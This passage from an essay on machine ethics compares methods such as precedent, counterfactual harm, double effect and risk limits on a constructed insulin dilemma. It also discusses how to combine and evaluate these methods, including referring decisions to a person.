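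The design also includes counterfactual cases, which are altered versions of stored ones. In *Counterfactual-Based Synthetic Case Generation*, Sen, Mainali and colleagues tested three ways of generating them on two sets of triage data and called the results encouraging. A counterfactual case can show how different facts would lead to a different decision. It does not estimate what would have happened to a patient under another treatment, so it cannot replace a measure of counterfactual harm.

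*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of system to insurance. For each plan, the system finds similar past decisions and estimates how much risk someone choosing that plan would accept. It then selects the plan that best fits a particular person. On 1,000 test questions, each asked for three imaginary people, it matched their attitudes to risk about as well as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, and slightly better for the person with a moderate attitude.

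The correct answers came from a neural network that had assigned a level of risk tolerance to every option, so the test measures whether a system can imitate a given attitude to risk. In Hal's case, somebody would still have to decide whose attitude the system should imitate, and Hal's and Carla's might differ.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a more general design but have not built it. It would describe each situation by its circumstances and by moral objectives such as minimising harm. For every circumstance *c* and objective *e*, it would store the number

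m = w(e, c) × P(e | c),

where *w* is a basic weight and P is the probability of giving that objective priority in those circumstances. A new situation would retrieve similar stored profiles, and the system would choose the action with the highest weighted expected value.

Upreti and colleagues also list properties that they would like to prove. One is consistency, which means that similar circumstances should produce similar priorities:

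‖P(E | C₁) − P(E | C₂)‖ ≤ L × d(C₁, C₂).

The left side is the difference in priorities, *d* is the distance between the two sets of circumstances, and L is a constant. This condition would prevent erratic verdicts, but someone has to define *d*. The difference between one and two doses of insulin in Carla's refrigerator looks small, but it could decide whether she lives.

Another property is that small changes in probability should cause only small changes in the decision. This is hard to combine with always choosing the action with the highest expected value. If the aim is to minimise deaths, Hal's choice changes abruptly when his hourly chance of dying passes about 0.29. A system could smooth the change only by choosing partly at random near that point.

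### When the methods disagree

The methods give different answers about the simple version of the Lost Insulin.

| Method | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Following the cabin precedent | Undecided | The hiker endangered nobody |
| Avoiding counterfactual harm, with λ = 1 | Take if *q* is below 0.09, otherwise wait | *q*, the chance that Hal would die by taking it and live by waiting |
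| Double effect | Wait | A required benefit of at least half a life |
| Minimising expected deaths | Take | 0.50 expected deaths against 0.84 |
| A 5% limit on the risk to each person | Wait | Carla's 0.25 chance of dying |
| Hypothetical retrospection | Take, or wait if theft counts equally | The list of principles |

Apart from *q*, the disagreements come from moral inputs, so better predictions would not remove them. A designer can respond by putting the methods in a fixed order, weighting them, or referring the case to a person.

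The machine might apply the methods in a fixed order, starting with any binding precedent. If there was none, it would rule out the options that exceed the limit on risk and compare expected deaths only among the rest. Under this order, Hal would have to wait. If expected deaths came first, he would take the insulin, and the other methods would matter only to break a rare tie. A fixed order is therefore useful only if the methods near the top often fail to settle the decision.

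A fixed order also assumes that the higher consideration always matters more, however small the risk to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that refuses to drive to fetch coffee because "don't kill" ranks above obedience. It argues that strict priorities can still work under uncertainty if other safeguards can bring the system to a safe state. Hal has no safe state to return to, since staying at home will probably kill him.

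Weighting avoids these extremes by letting a large gain on one consideration outweigh a small loss on another. It assumes a common scale, which precedents don't provide because they record a verdict but not the strength of the case for it. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tried a voting system in which each moral theory has a limited budget of votes and more credible theories count for more. Kolker and colleagues note that this system doesn't easily compare a theory that scores actions with one that only permits or forbids them.

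Voting among methods also risks counting the same evidence more than once. Minimising deaths, avoiding harm and hypothetical retrospection all use 0.25 for Carla's risk, so their agreement means little if that figure is wrong.

Referral requires a suitable person who is available, has the authority to decide and can answer in time. If Hal's risk is constant within each hour, a ten-minute delay gives him about a 14% chance of dying. The person also needs to see the conflicting verdicts and the reasons for them, since a shortened list of options can cause mistakes. Carla would be the best person to ask, because her consent would remove much of the problem, but in the story Hal cannot reach her.

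Referring the decision to a person is the most defensible response when delay does little harm, because it avoids treating a moral disagreement as if a formula had settled it. Designers still have to decide in advance what the machine does if nobody answers. For a household robot, that default could matter more than the rule for referral, because people are hardest to reach in emergencies.

### Tests beyond constructed examples

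Zhong and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate machine ethics systems. Researchers usually choose their own criteria and scenarios, so results are hard to compare. Nearly half of the papers on top-down systems that Zhong and colleagues examined included no evaluation.

Some evaluations test whether a system follows a stated principle. In one experiment, a small robot had to stop another robot, which stood in for a person, from reaching a virtual hole. Other researchers have used formal proofs to check that such a robot's program always obeys its rule. Such a proof can reveal programming errors but cannot show that the rule is good.

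Other evaluations compare a system's answers with human judgements. Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral verdicts, often gave the same answers as people, but critics objected that describing what people think does not establish what is right. The widely used ETHICS dataset covers several moral theories but contains only scenarios with a clear answer, so it cannot show how a combined system would handle a case like Hal's, where the methods conflict.

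The survey calls case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated" and attributes its decline to machine learning. That judgement now looks premature, because language models have made it much easier to use cases written in ordinary prose. The survey also recommends more hybrid systems, in which data supplements explicit principles.

Tests of the combined designs have been narrow. The 2023 program handled one library dilemma under several sets of values, the 2025 planner handled variations on the Lost Insulin case, and the triage system handled simulated emergencies and constructed insurance choices. These tests show that the programs run and respond to their moral inputs as intended, but not that combining methods improves decisions.

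To find that out, researchers could remove one method at a time, as McLaren did with part of SIROCCO, and ask people who had not seen the system's answers to judge the decisions. Someone other than the designers would have to write some of the cases, because a designer who chooses the outcomes, probabilities and principles has already made many of the moral judgements.
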